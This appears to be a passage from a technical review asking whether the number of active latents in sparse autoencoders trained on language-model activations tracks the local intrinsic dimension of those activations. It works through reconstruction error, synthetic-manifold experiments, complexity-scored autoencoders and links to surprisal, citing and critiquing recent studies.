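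TopK latents can be confined to an arc more easily, because TopK compares their scores with one another and an activation with a larger norm raises all the scores together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that, in a language model, TopK latents divide the space around the days of the week by angle, while latents trained with an L1 penalty divide it along straight boundaries.

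Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curved feature. In *capture*, one small group of latents reconstructs the whole shape. The group has at most as many latents as the flat space containing the shape has dimensions, which is two for a circle. In *shattering*, different parts of the shape activate nearly separate sets of latents. In *dilution*, these sets overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole shape. On a circle, the active count is at most two under capture, can be one under shattering, and can be more than two under dilution.

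They produced capture, shattering and dilution in TopK autoencoders trained on sums of synthetic shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. Capture was best when K was about 4. Smaller values led to shattering, and larger ones led to dilution, with many redundant latents active at each point. The shapes were the same throughout, so their dimensions could not explain the change.

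On layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they trained five types of autoencoder and found dilution. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only after the number of latents far exceeded the dimension of the flat space containing the concept's shape. That number covers the whole shape, so it could be larger than the count on any one token. But the latents for years suggest that the count on a single token is also too high. Some fire on years with a particular final digit, whatever the decade, and others fire on a particular decade. A year such as 1994 can therefore activate both kinds, even though the years lie in order along a single curve, which is locally one-dimensional.

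Despite these exceptions, the count and the dimension can still correlate, depending on how much the mix of features differs between tokens. A token with 10 independently varying features, 10 constant ones and 5 circles that each take two latents has a count of 30 and a dimension of 15. A token with twice as many features of every kind has a count of 60 and a dimension of 30, so across such tokens the two would correlate perfectly. But a token with 30 constant features would also have a count of 30, with a dimension of zero.

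### Variation left in the reconstruction error

Most of the exceptions so far push the count above the dimension. Reconstruction error pushes it below, because variation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce is still present in the activations. If two features activate latents and three weaker ones vary below the threshold, the count is two and the dimension is five.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show how severe this can become when variation is spread over many directions. They model an activation as a stable cue, such as the word "wait" in a passage of reasoning, plus random variation of a fixed total size $b$ divided evenly among $n$ further directions. The dictionary contains every direction, so a missing latent cannot be the cause of any error. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$, a latent is active only if its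 coefficient exceeds $\lambda/2$ in size. The threshold, measured in standard deviations of one coefficient, is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of the part recovered from the $n$ directions is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

Since $u^2$ is proportional to $n$, this limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The table gives the model's results for $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, counting coefficients of either sign.

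| Directions of variation | Standard deviation along each | Chance of exceeding the threshold | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 62% | 2.5 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 21% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.00006% | 0.0002 |

The count first rises with the dimension and then falls almost to zero, although the total variation is the same in every row. If tokens in a real model differed mainly in how widely their variation was spread, the correlation between count and dimension could be negative. This deliberately simplified model assumes the best possible values for the latents instead of those a trained encoder would compute.

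In trained autoencoders, the error contains structure. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the Gemma Scope autoencoders on about 247,000 activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. A linear function of the activation explained 30% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, averaged over the coordinates, whereas pure noise would be unpredictable. They infer that the autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

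The reconstruction error can be divided into three parts: features the autoencoder has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can represent, and inaccuracies the autoencoder introduces. The unlearned features and the dense component belong to the activations, so they add to the local dimension without activating latents of their own. The introduced inaccuracies affect only the reconstruction, not the dimension of the activations.

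Wider dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the share of variance left unexplained in the same layer, where $w$ is the number of latents in the dictionary:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,w^{-0.317}$$

The fitted curve leaves 31% unexplained at 16,384 latents and 22% at about a million. Extrapolated to an unlimited number of latents, it levels off at 18.6%. Shi and colleagues warn that this limit describes the fitted curve and does not prove that every method must leave that much unexplained.

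The variation left in the reconstruction errors can affect an estimate of dimension more than its share of the variance suggests. Suppose the reconstructions contain 80% of the variance and vary in only 5 directions, while the errors contain the other 20%, spread evenly over several hundred directions. Among 15,000 reference activations, some will closely match a given token in the 5 directions, but almost none will in the several hundred. The errors of any two tokens are therefore about equally far apart, and most of the distance between nearest neighbours comes from the errors. The estimated dimension then mainly reflects variation that the active latents do not represent.

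It would be hard to correct the active count for the variation the autoencoder misses, because that variation differs systematically between tokens and the count is a poor guide to its size. The activation predicted 86% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. In all but the first few layers, it was a much better predictor than the active count, the token's identity, the model's loss or the activation's length. Tokens that a small autoencoder reconstructed badly also tended to have large errors in a bigger one.

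### Supports that change between neighbours

The ceiling on the dimension also fails if nearby activations have different supports. Lubana and colleagues consider activations that lie on a smooth manifold of dimension $m$ and an autoencoder that uses exactly K latents on each activation. Their proposition states that if K is no larger than $m$ and the reconstruction error is low, some neighbourhood contains two activations with different supports.

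The proof is by contradiction. If the support were constant throughout every neighbourhood, the reconstructions would lie in a region of K dimensions while the activations fill $m$ dimensions. If K is smaller than $m$, the reconstructions must miss some of the variation, which contradicts the assumption of low error.

This reasoning does not apply when K equals $m$, and in that case the proposition can be false. Let the activations be

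$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2, \qquad 1 < a_1, a_2 < 2$$

with $d_1$ and $d_2$ independent. They fill a flat two-dimensional region. An autoencoder with K = 2 can activate these two latents everywhere and reconstruct every activation exactly, with no change of support. Lubana and colleagues include K = $m$ in the main statement, but the version they prove in the appendix requires K to be strictly smaller than $m$.

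Even with K below $m$, the support can stay the same over short distances if the reconstruction is allowed some error. Suppose the activations are spread evenly over a disc of radius $r$ and only one latent is active. The latent can follow at most one of the two directions, so the average squared error is at least $r^2/4$. If an average squared error of 0.01 is allowed, one latent can be enough for a disc of radius 0.2. On a larger disc, the support has to change to keep the error that low.

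The proposition assumes a fixed K, as in TopK, but the same reasoning applies to a token in an autoencoder whose active count varies. If the token's count is below the local dimension and the reconstruction is nearly exact, some of its neighbours must have different supports. Supports can also change when the count exceeds the dimension, so a change in support doesn't show that the count is below the dimension. For example, on a circle with four latents, two latents are active at a time and the dimension is one, but the active pair still changes every quarter turn.

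### Why neighbours rarely share a support

The proof of the ceiling relies on comparing activations with identical supports, but a nearest-neighbour estimate seldom has enough of them. With 50 active latents out of 16,384, there are about $10^{146}$ possible supports, though most never occur because latents fire in related groups. Whether the ceiling applies to the estimate therefore depends on how often two similar activations have exactly the same support, which the number of possible supports alone cannot determine.

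In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, researchers placed a noun in the sentence "This is a ..." and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as a colour or a size. Ideally, the latents for "shovel" would stay active in "yellow shovel", and others would become active for the colour. In synthetic data, sufficiently wide autoencoders largely preserved the existing latents when a second feature was added. But in language models, the adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun.

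Some of these latents may have stopped firing after only a small change in the activation. Of the lost latents that had also been active in earlier layers, about 80% had scores on the noun that were close to zero rather than strongly negative. TopK makes the set of active latents change even more often, because once K latents are active, each new one must replace another.

Even a small rate of change per latent makes identical supports rare. If each of 50 active latents has an independent 99% chance of staying active on a neighbour, all 50 stay active 61% of the time. This falls to 8% if each latent's chance is 95%, and to about one in 70,000 if it is 80%, the lower end of the losses with adjectives. These figures are only a guide, because latents do not change independently. They also leave out latents that become active on the neighbour, which would make identical supports rarer still.

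If 15,000 activations were each as similar to a token as "yellow shovel" is to "shovel", then at the 80% rate an average of 0.2 of them would keep all the token's latents. Finding 100 that did would take about 7 million such activations. An ordinary reference set contains few activations that similar. In ten dimensions, even the 100th nearest of 15,000 can lie more than halfway to the edge of the data.

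A practical estimate of local dimension combines neighbours with many different sets of active latents, whereas the active count describes only one token's set. Suppose a token has 50 active latents, and 40 of them have nearly constant values across its 100 nearest neighbours. Those 40 add to the count without affecting the estimate. If another 60 latents fire on some of the neighbours but not on the token, they can raise the estimate even though the count excludes them.

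## What has been measured on synthetic data and on language models

Researchers choose the dimension of synthetic data, so they can compare it directly with the number of latents an autoencoder uses. In two studies that did this, some autoencoders used more latents on higher-dimensional data. For language models, no published study appears to have paired active counts with estimates of local intrinsic dimension for the same tokens. The closest studies replace one or both of these measures with a different quantity.

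### Manifolds of known dimension

Lu and colleagues proved that the number of active latents equals the dimension for VAEase, their variant of the variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder computes a mean $\mu_j$ and a noise level $\sigma_j$ for each latent $j$, and the decoder receives a random draw from around that mean. Training pushes every latent towards pure noise, with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$, unless the latent helps to reconstruct the input. In this design, a latent is active if it has very little noise.

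The decoder of an ordinary variational autoencoder cannot reliably distinguish noisy latents from informative ones, so it tends to use the same latents on every input. VAEase multiplies each latent by $1-\sigma_j$ before decoding, which sets a latent to zero when it is pure noise. A latent can then be active on some inputs and inactive on others, as in a sparse autoencoder.

Apart from a term that depends only on $\gamma$, the loss for one input is the average over the noise of

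$$\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{2\gamma} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the size of error that the model allows for. The model learns $\gamma$ during training, and it falls towards zero as the reconstructions improve. A latent that is pure noise adds nothing to the sum. An active latent has a $\sigma_j^2$ of about $\gamma$, so it adds about $\frac{1}{2}\log(1/\gamma)$.

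Suppose that leaving out one direction of variation causes a squared error of 0.01. When $\gamma$ is 0.0001, the error adds 50 to the loss, while an active latent that removes it would add only about 4.6. When $\gamma$ is 0.00000001, the error adds 500,000 and the latent about 9.2. Once $\gamma$ is small enough, activating a latent for every direction in which the data vary lowers the loss, and activating any more raises it.

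The theorem covers data that lie on several manifolds, which may overlap, and requires the number of latents to be at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the best solution reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and at almost every point its number of active latents equals the dimension of the manifold that contains the point.

This agreement holds for each input, but it doesn't carry over directly to the autoencoders used on language models. The decoder in the theorem can be curved, so it can trace an arc by varying a single latent, whereas a linear decoder needs two to reproduce the arc exactly. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. Lu and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more likely than VAEase to get stuck in local minima. In a simplified case with a known orthonormal dictionary, the VAEase loss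 has one minimum for each input, apart from changes of sign, while the loss of a sparse autoencoder can have $2^n$ minima for an input with $n$ coordinates.

In their first test, Lu and colleagues placed 500,000 points on three flat four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents on the three subspaces. An autoencoder with an L1 penalty used 10, 11 and 8, and a TopK autoencoder with K = 4 used 10, 10 and 7. The ordinary variational autoencoder used 13 on each, close to the subspaces' total of 12 dimensions.

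The second test had four curved manifolds in a 100-dimensional space, two of dimension 5 and two of dimension 10. Lu and colleagues generated each one by passing random numbers through a different neural network, and they gave the autoencoders nonlinear decoders. The log penalty in the table adds up the logarithms of the latents' sizes, which comes closer than L1 to counting the active ones.

| Method | Manifold 1 (dimension 5) | Manifold 2 (dimension 5) | Manifold 3 (dimension 10) | Manifold 4 (dimension 10) |
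|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 20 | 26 | 39 | 29 |
| Log penalty | 15 | 28 | 39 | 31 |
| TopK, K = 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 17 | 21 | 20 | 19 |
| VAEase | 5 | 5 | 11 | 11 |

All three sparse autoencoders used more latents on both ten-dimensional manifolds than on either five-dimensional one, but their counts did not match the dimensions. This ordering is weak evidence that the counts track dimension, because a random ranking of the four manifolds would place both ten-dimensional ones above both five-dimensional ones one time in six. The counts also differed between manifolds of equal dimension. With the log penalty, the counts for the two five-dimensional manifolds differed by 13 latents, while those for the second and fourth manifolds, whose dimensions differ by a factor of two, differed by only 3. With the L1 penalty, the count rose by 48% on average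 when the dimension doubled.

Lu and colleagues calculated these counts for each manifold as a whole, not for single inputs. They averaged the absolute value of each latent over all the test points from a manifold, then split the latents into an active and an inactive group at the threshold that made the averages within each group most alike. For latents with averages of 2.0, 1.8, 0.1 and 0, the first two would be active, so the count would be two.

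Such a count can include latents that are never active together. Suppose K is 4, half the points on a manifold activate latents 1 to 4, and the other half activate latents 5 to 8. Every point has an active count of 4, but the manifold has a count of 8. This must have happened with TopK in the second test, because no point could have more than 10 active latents, yet the counts for the ten-dimensional manifolds were 18 and 19. Lu and colleagues similarly attribute TopK's errors on the flat subspaces to its failure to use one consistent set of latents for each subspace.

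TopK's counts therefore still followed the order of the dimensions, even though it limited every point to 10 active latents. The counts were higher on the ten-dimensional manifolds because the set of active latents varied more from point to point. The same could be true of the L1 and log penalties, so the table doesn't show whether individual points on those manifolds had more active latents. The L1 count also depends on the threshold above which a latent counts as active. When Lu and colleagues plotted the latents' values for images of handwritten digits, the log penalty left a clear gap between active and inactive latents, but the L1 penalty did not.

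Lu and colleagues also tested VAEase on images. They trained a generator that turns 16 random numbers into a picture of a digit, so its pictures can vary in at most 16 independent directions. VAEase used 14.93 active latents on average, which is within that limit. Two dimension estimators based on diffusion models, a type of image generator, gave 106 and 170.

### Clusters of unequal dimension

*Projecting Assumptions* comes closer to measuring the active count itself. The researchers represented five concepts as clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters have 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The points in each cluster vary equally in all of its directions, and the total variance is similar across clusters. They trained several types of autoencoder at a range of sparsity levels and compared the number of active latents across clusters.

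TopK autoencoders use a fixed number of latents, K, by design, and they reconstructed higher-dimensional clusters less accurately. They explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents on higher-dimensional clusters, though to different extents, and explained 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters at nearly all sparsity levels.

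The count was not guaranteed to rise with dimension. The clusters have similar total variance, so each direction of a high-dimensional cluster has less of it. If the total variance is 1, the standard deviation along each direction is 0.41 in the six-dimensional cluster and 0.09 in the 126-dimensional one. In the simplified model of Ma and colleagues, spreading a fixed amount of variation over more directions eventually left almost no latents above the threshold. That did not happen in this experiment, presumably because the autoencoders' penalties were light enough to keep the errors small. Autoencoders for language models usually leave more of the variance unexplained, so their counts may not rise with dimension.

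At one setting, the active counts of a new type of autoencoder called SpaDE matched the clusters' dimensions almost exactly. SpaDE measures the squared distance from the input to each of many learned reference points and converts these distances into latent values that add up to 1, most of them zero. Each reconstruction is therefore a weighted average of a few learned vectors, plus a constant. The weighted averages of three vectors fill at most a triangle, which has two dimensions, so reproducing a cluster of dimension 30 exactly takes at least 31 active latents. The match appeared only at that setting, and a researcher could not have used the match to choose the setting without already knowing the dimensions.

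The largest dimension in this experiment was 21 times the smallest, and each point belonged to only one cluster. Tokens in a language model may differ much less in dimension, and their activations combine many features. The experiment therefore shows that ReLU and JumpReLU counts can follow dimension under favourable conditions, when little else differs between the groups.

Another experiment in *Projecting Assumptions* suggests that differences in activation norm can also distort active counts. The experiment placed clusters on a plane at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not isolate the clusters near the origin, because they also fired on points farther out in the same direction. A distant cluster would therefore tend to activate more latents than a nearby one of the same dimension.

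### Counts on language-model activations

*Projecting Assumptions* also studies a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar with English-like word order. In the model's middle layer, the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance in activations differed between parts of speech. TopK autoencoders also needed a different number of active latents (K) for each part of speech to bring the reconstruction error below 5%.

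However, this experiment used a global, linear measure of dimension. The activations of nouns could occupy many directions as a group while varying in only a few around any one noun. Parts of speech also differ in how many distinct words they contain, which affects nearest-neighbour estimates, as Osman and colleagues found.

Lu and colleagues compared the average active counts of five types of autoencoder on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model. They tuned the penalties of the L1 and log autoencoders to give similar reconstruction errors.

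| Method | Average active count | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| VAEase | 22.5 | 39.5 |
| TopK, K = 30 | 30.0 | 45.1 |
| L1 penalty | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| Log penalty | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Ordinary variational autoencoder | 87.9 | 48.0 |

The activations, and hence their dimension, were the same in every row, but the highest average count was almost four times the lowest. VAEase had both the lowest count and the lowest error, so a higher count did not always mean a better reconstruction. An average count is therefore not an estimate of the activations' dimension. The counts could still correlate with local dimension across tokens, because autoencoders that use different numbers of latents might rank the tokens similarly. The dictionaries had only 300 latents for activations with 512 coordinates, whereas dictionaries for language models usually have many more latents than coordinates.

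### Position in the text

If active counts follow dimension, they should rise along a text, as intrinsic dimension did when Lubana and colleagues measured it in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. But their estimate is not local. For the activations at the same position in $M$ different texts, each scaled to length one, they computed

$$\hat{d} = \frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2}$$

For activations of length one, $x_i \cdot x_j$ is the cosine similarity, so the estimate is one divided by the average squared similarity between texts. If the activations spread equally over 20 perpendicular directions, that average is 1/20 and the estimate is 20. Researchers call this quantity an effective rank.

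The effective rank counts the linear directions that a whole set of activations occupies, weighted by how much each contributes. Points spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin have an effective rank of two, although their local dimension is one. Lubana and colleagues chose this measure after finding that better-known estimators, including local ones, either required too much computation or levelled off.

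The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so a component that all activations share can lower the estimate. Suppose half of each activation's squared length lies along one shared direction and the other half is spread over 1,000 further directions. The effective rank is about 4. If only a quarter lies along the shared direction, the effective rank rises to about 16, although the activations still vary in the same 1,000 directions. A shared component that weakens along the text could therefore raise the effective rank without any new directions of variation.

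When Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text as a control, the estimate stayed almost constant. This confirms that the rise depends on position. It doesn't show why, because shuffling gives every position the same mix of early and late tokens, which would remove any trend across positions.

Their claim that standard autoencoders assume the same sparsity at every position comes from the training objective. Minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda R(a_t)$ on each token's latents is equivalent to finding the most probable latents under a certain prior, meaning a probability distribution assumed before seeing the data. The penalties for different tokens add up, so the prior probabilities multiply:

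$$P(a_1,\dots,a_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(a_t)}$$

Each token contributes the same function, and no factor links one token to another. The prior distribution of active counts is therefore the same at every position.

A trained autoencoder's active count can rise with token position if its activation rule lets the count vary, but no study appears to have published standard autoencoders' active counts by position alongside the intrinsic dimension. Lubana and colleagues trained ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, so this comparison would need little new training. Even if both quantities rose with position, they might be unrelated among tokens at the same position.

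Lubana and colleagues compared the number of active latents with the number of directions in which their values vary, using a new type of autoencoder they call a Temporal Feature Analyzer. It divides each activation into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In Gemma-2-2B, an average of about 2,000 latents were active in the predictable part, but their values over a text had an effective rank of only 20 to 30, so most of them must have varied together.

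The active count measured in this language model far exceeds the number of directions in which the latents vary. The gap is probably much larger than in a standard sparse autoencoder, because the training objective doesn't limit how many latents represent the predictable part.

### Counts set by a complexity score

In AdaptiveK, the active count rises with the predicted complexity of the text because Yao and colleagues designed it to. In Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with GPT-4.1-mini's ratings. A fixed formula converts the predicted score $c$ into K. The examples in the paper fit

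$$K = 20 + \frac{300}{1+e^{-0.6(c-5)}}$$

A passage with a score of 3.18 gets a K of 95. A passage with a score of 9.19 gets a K of 298, although it activated only 242 latents.

The limit K depends on the activation only through the score $c$, so two activations with the same score get the same K, however much their surroundings differ. In a final phase of training, Yao and colleagues adjust the scoring function together with the autoencoder, but a penalty keeps the function close to its original form.

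If K correlated with local intrinsic dimension, $c$ would show almost the same correlation without an autoencoder, because K is a rescaled version of $c$. The correlation would be evidence that GPT-4.1-mini's complexity scores are related to the geometry of the activations, but not that an autoencoder, without being made to, uses more latents where the dimension is higher.

The reconstruction results are more informative. At the same sparsity, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction errors than seven other types of autoencoder in models from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Complex passages may therefore need more latents than simple ones. However, AdaptiveK also has its own training procedure, and Yao and colleagues trained all the autoencoders on only 250,000 activations, each from the last token of a passage. Assigning the same set of K values to passages at random would show how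 much of the improvement comes from matching K to complexity.

One of the seven comparison autoencoders, BatchTopK, lets the active count vary but does not use the complexity score. If its counts also rose with the score, that would be evidence that count and complexity are related even when the autoencoder's design does not link them. Testing whether counts track local dimension would still require a separate measurement.

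### Dimension before and after encoding

In *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements through three language models. They estimated the dimension of the activations and of the latent values that existing autoencoders computed from those activations. To do this, they reduced both sets of vectors to 50 coordinates with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and clustered the results. The table shows the average dimension of the clusters before and after encoding.

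| Model | Months | Weekdays | Chemical elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 11 | 3.01 → 3.25 | 3.29 → 3.78 | 2.58 → 2.86 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 5 | 3.01 → 3.15 | 3.32 → 3.81 | 3.19 → 2.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 2.77 → 3.00 | 3.80 → 4.24 | 2.89 → 3.13 |

The estimate rose in eight of the nine cases, although the paper's text gives seven. Sun, Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse encoding adds degrees of freedom, which they connect with the separation of overlapping features. The nine cases are not independent, because the same three concepts appear in every model. If they were independent, and rises and falls were equally likely, eight or more rises would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

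The method makes the small increases hard to interpret. Nearest-neighbour estimators use only distances, which UMAP does not preserve. The clusters before and after encoding also don't contain the same tokens. For example, months in GPT-2 formed 22 clusters before encoding and 18 after. The paper's appendix defines dimension as the number of principal directions that each explain more than about 1% of a cluster's variance, but its pseudocode uses TwoNN. A cluster could have as few as 10 points, and a TwoNN estimate from 10 points has a standard deviation of about a third of its value.

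Theory also gives reason to doubt that encoding adds dimensions. A ReLU encoder is Lipschitz, so by Schulte and Rügamer's argument it cannot raise the true dimension at a point. The argument doesn't directly cover TopK and JumpReLU encoders, because their outputs can jump, but they are affine wherever the set of active latents stays fixed, so they cannot add dimensions there either. A higher estimate after encoding must then come from a change in distances at the scale of the measurement, or from UMAP and the clustering.

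Sun, Wu and colleagues also examined whether the latent values form a stratified space. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the activations and computed the rank of a matrix built from the latent values. For weekdays in GPT-2, the rank rose from 88 without noise to 183 with the most noise. They interpret such changes as proof of stratification. But random noise can activate inactive latents and make their values vary independently, so the rank could rise even if the original activations lay on a single smooth manifold.

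None of these measurements is an active count. The dimension after encoding describes how the latent values vary within a cluster, and many latents can be active without varying.

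## Whether surprisal accounts for either quantity

An unexpected token could activate more latents and also have an activation in a region where activations vary in more directions. The active count and the local dimension would then be correlated even if neither depended on the other. Researchers have compared dimension with surprisal several times, but only for whole texts or at the ends of texts. They have rarely compared active counts with surprisal.

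### Which surprisal belongs with an activation

Let $w_t$ be the token at position $t$. The surprisal of the token just read and the entropy of the prediction that follows it are

$$s_t = -\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid w_{\leq t}) \log p(v \mid w_{\leq t})$$

The surprisal of the next token is $s_{t+1}$. Suppose a text begins "She flew to San", and the model gave "San" a probability of 1/32. After reading "San", the model gives "Francisco" a probability of 1/2 and eight other tokens, including "Diego", a probability of 1/16 each. At "San", the surprisal of the token just read is 5 bits and the entropy of the prediction is 2.5 bits. The surprisal of the next token will be 1 bit if it is "Francisco" and 4 bits if it is "Diego".

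The activation at "San" should be compared with the surprisal of "San" and the entropy of the next-token prediction, because the text up to and including "San" determines all three. The next token's surprisal also depends on which city follows. The active count and the estimated dimension at "San" are the same whichever city it is, so they can correlate with that surprisal only as far as the text so far predicts it. For example, suppose the entropy is 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms) at half the tokens and 3 nats at the other half, and the surprisals scatter around these values with a standard deviation of 2 nats. A count that correlated perfectly with the entropy would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the next token's surprisal.

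*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures how well the activation predicts the next token's surprisal in eight models. The share of variance explained ranged from 20% in Pythia-160M to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B.

*From Simulation to Enaction* reports that activations in Llama-3.1-70B also encode the surprisal of the token just read. The researchers binned layer 21 activations by surprisal and averaged each bin. The averages lay in order along a curve, and binning by the entropy of the next prediction gave a similar curve. Shifting activations towards the high-surprisal end of the first curve raised this entropy by about as much as surprisal differed between bins. Shifting them along the entropy curve, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the entropy by at most 0.06 nats.

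A surprising token tends to make the next prediction less certain, so a count that correlates with surprisal will probably also correlate with the uncertainty of the next prediction. The curves don't show that surprising tokens activate more latents, because an autoencoder can follow a curve by switching from one latent to the next while the number of active latents stays the same.

The curves for a chat model's own responses ran nearly perpendicular to those for web text, so an autoencoder trained on web text may represent surprisal poorly in a chat. The chat model's responses also offer little variation to study, since their median entropy was 0.02 nats, compared with 1.74 for web text.

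### Average surprisal and the dimension of a prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues treated each prompt as a cloud of 1,024 points, one for each token. They took the prompts from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, and ran them through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. At every layer they estimated the cloud's dimension, mainly with GRIDE, comparing each token's distances to its second and fourth nearest neighbours. They repeated the analysis in Llama with Expected Simplex Skewness and TLE, averaging estimates from 10 and 20 neighbours respectively.

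Prompts with higher average surprisal had higher intrinsic dimensions in all four models, from the early layers onwards, with all three estimators. For OPT, the Spearman rank correlation between surprisal and dimension was 0.69 with TwoNN and 0.73 with GRIDE based on distances to the fourth and eighth nearest neighbours.

Their explanation concerns the last layer. The model multiplies each last-layer activation by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

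$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The matrix hardly changes how prompts compare in dimension. In Llama, the logarithms of the dimensions before and after the multiplication had a correlation of 0.98. Over a long prompt, average surprisal is also nearly equal to average entropy. It remains to explain why entropy should rise with the dimension of the logits, and here Viswanathan and colleagues offer a simplified case. If $n$ tokens are possible and every set of probabilities for them is equally likely, the expected entropy in nats is

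$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

If a probability distribution over $n$ tokens is drawn uniformly at random, its average entropy is 0.5 nats for 2 tokens, 1.93 for 10 and 4.19 for 100. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they vary in $n-1$ directions, and the average entropy grows roughly as the logarithm of that dimension. For the real prompts in Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and the average entropy was 0.6.

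In the simplified case, dimension and entropy both rise because more tokens are possible. Pedashenko and colleagues give counterexamples in which one changes and the other doesn't. Multiplying all logits by the same factor greater than 1 makes the probabilities more extreme but leaves the dimension unchanged. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.37 nats, and doubling the logits lowers it to 0.09. A vocabulary with many synonyms raises the entropy without changing any activation. Pedashenko and colleagues acknowledge that training restricts what real models do, so dimension and entropy may still be linked in practice, even though these cases show that they don't have to be.

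The choice of texts may explain part of the conflict between Pedashenko and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues. Pedashenko and colleagues excluded texts with dimensions outside the range from 2 to 18. They found that looping text has extremely low dimensions and disconnected fragments have extremely high ones. Such texts are probably also unusually easy or hard to predict, so excluding them would weaken the correlation between dimension and surprisal. In their own data, the correlation that remained after they controlled for length was mostly among texts of very low dimension. Many of their texts were also much shorter than 1,024 tokens, which makes the dimension estimates noisier.

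Repetition could connect dimension and surprisal across prompts, because repeated words are easier to predict and Pedashenko and colleagues found higher dimensions in texts with a more varied vocabulary. But repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shuffling a prompt's tokens keeps the words and their frequencies the same, yet Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raised the dimension, and it should also raise surprisal.

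Viswanathan and colleagues took a 20-token sequence from each prompt and formed a single cloud from the activations at the last tokens of all the sequences. Shuffling the sequences had the opposite effect on this cloud, lowering its dimension. Whether less predictable text has a higher dimension therefore depends on which activations make up the cloud.

The relation also changes between layers. Viswanathan and colleagues used a tuned lens, a trained mapping that produces a provisional prediction from a middle layer, to compare each layer's dimension with the entropy of that layer's prediction. The correlation was positive from the middle layers onwards in the Pythia models, but in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only near the output. They do not explain the Llama result.

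Matched sentences give similar evidence. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared simple sentences with more complex ones in six models. One pair was "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The complex sentences always had higher average surprisal, and the cloud of their last-token activations usually had a higher dimension. For sentences like the politicians and potters pair, the difference in dimension disappeared after the middle layers in some models and reversed in four of the six. Surprisal cannot explain that reversal, because a sentence's average surprisal in a given model does not vary by layer. Across the sets of sentences, the maximum dimension largely tracked input length.

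### The local dimension at the end of an excerpt

Domenichelli and colleagues estimated dimension at the last token's activation in each of 2,000 excerpts from the Pile, using 1,000 neighbours per estimate. The excerpts were at most 100 tokens long. They then correlated the estimates with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average surprisal in nats. A Spearman correlation depends only on order, so it is the same for perplexity and average surprisal.

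| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.088 | 0.373 | 0.299 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.095 | 0.490 | 0.348 |
| Apertus-8B | −0.097 | 0.159 | 0.124 |

The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, although surprisal is computed from the model's output. The square of the highest correlation is only 0.24, so the excerpts' perplexity ranks account for about a quarter of the variation in their dimension ranks in Qwen, and for 3% in Apertus.

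Linguistic features predicted the dimension much better than perplexity did. Domenichelli and colleagues measured 46 features of each excerpt, such as its length, the share of nouns and the typical frequency of its tokens. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and tested it on excerpts it had not seen. In the middle layers, the features explained 51% of the variance in dimension in Pythia, 55% in Qwen and 44% in Apertus. A forest that used only the logarithm of perplexity explained 0.6% in Qwen and did worse than always guessing the average dimension in the other two models.

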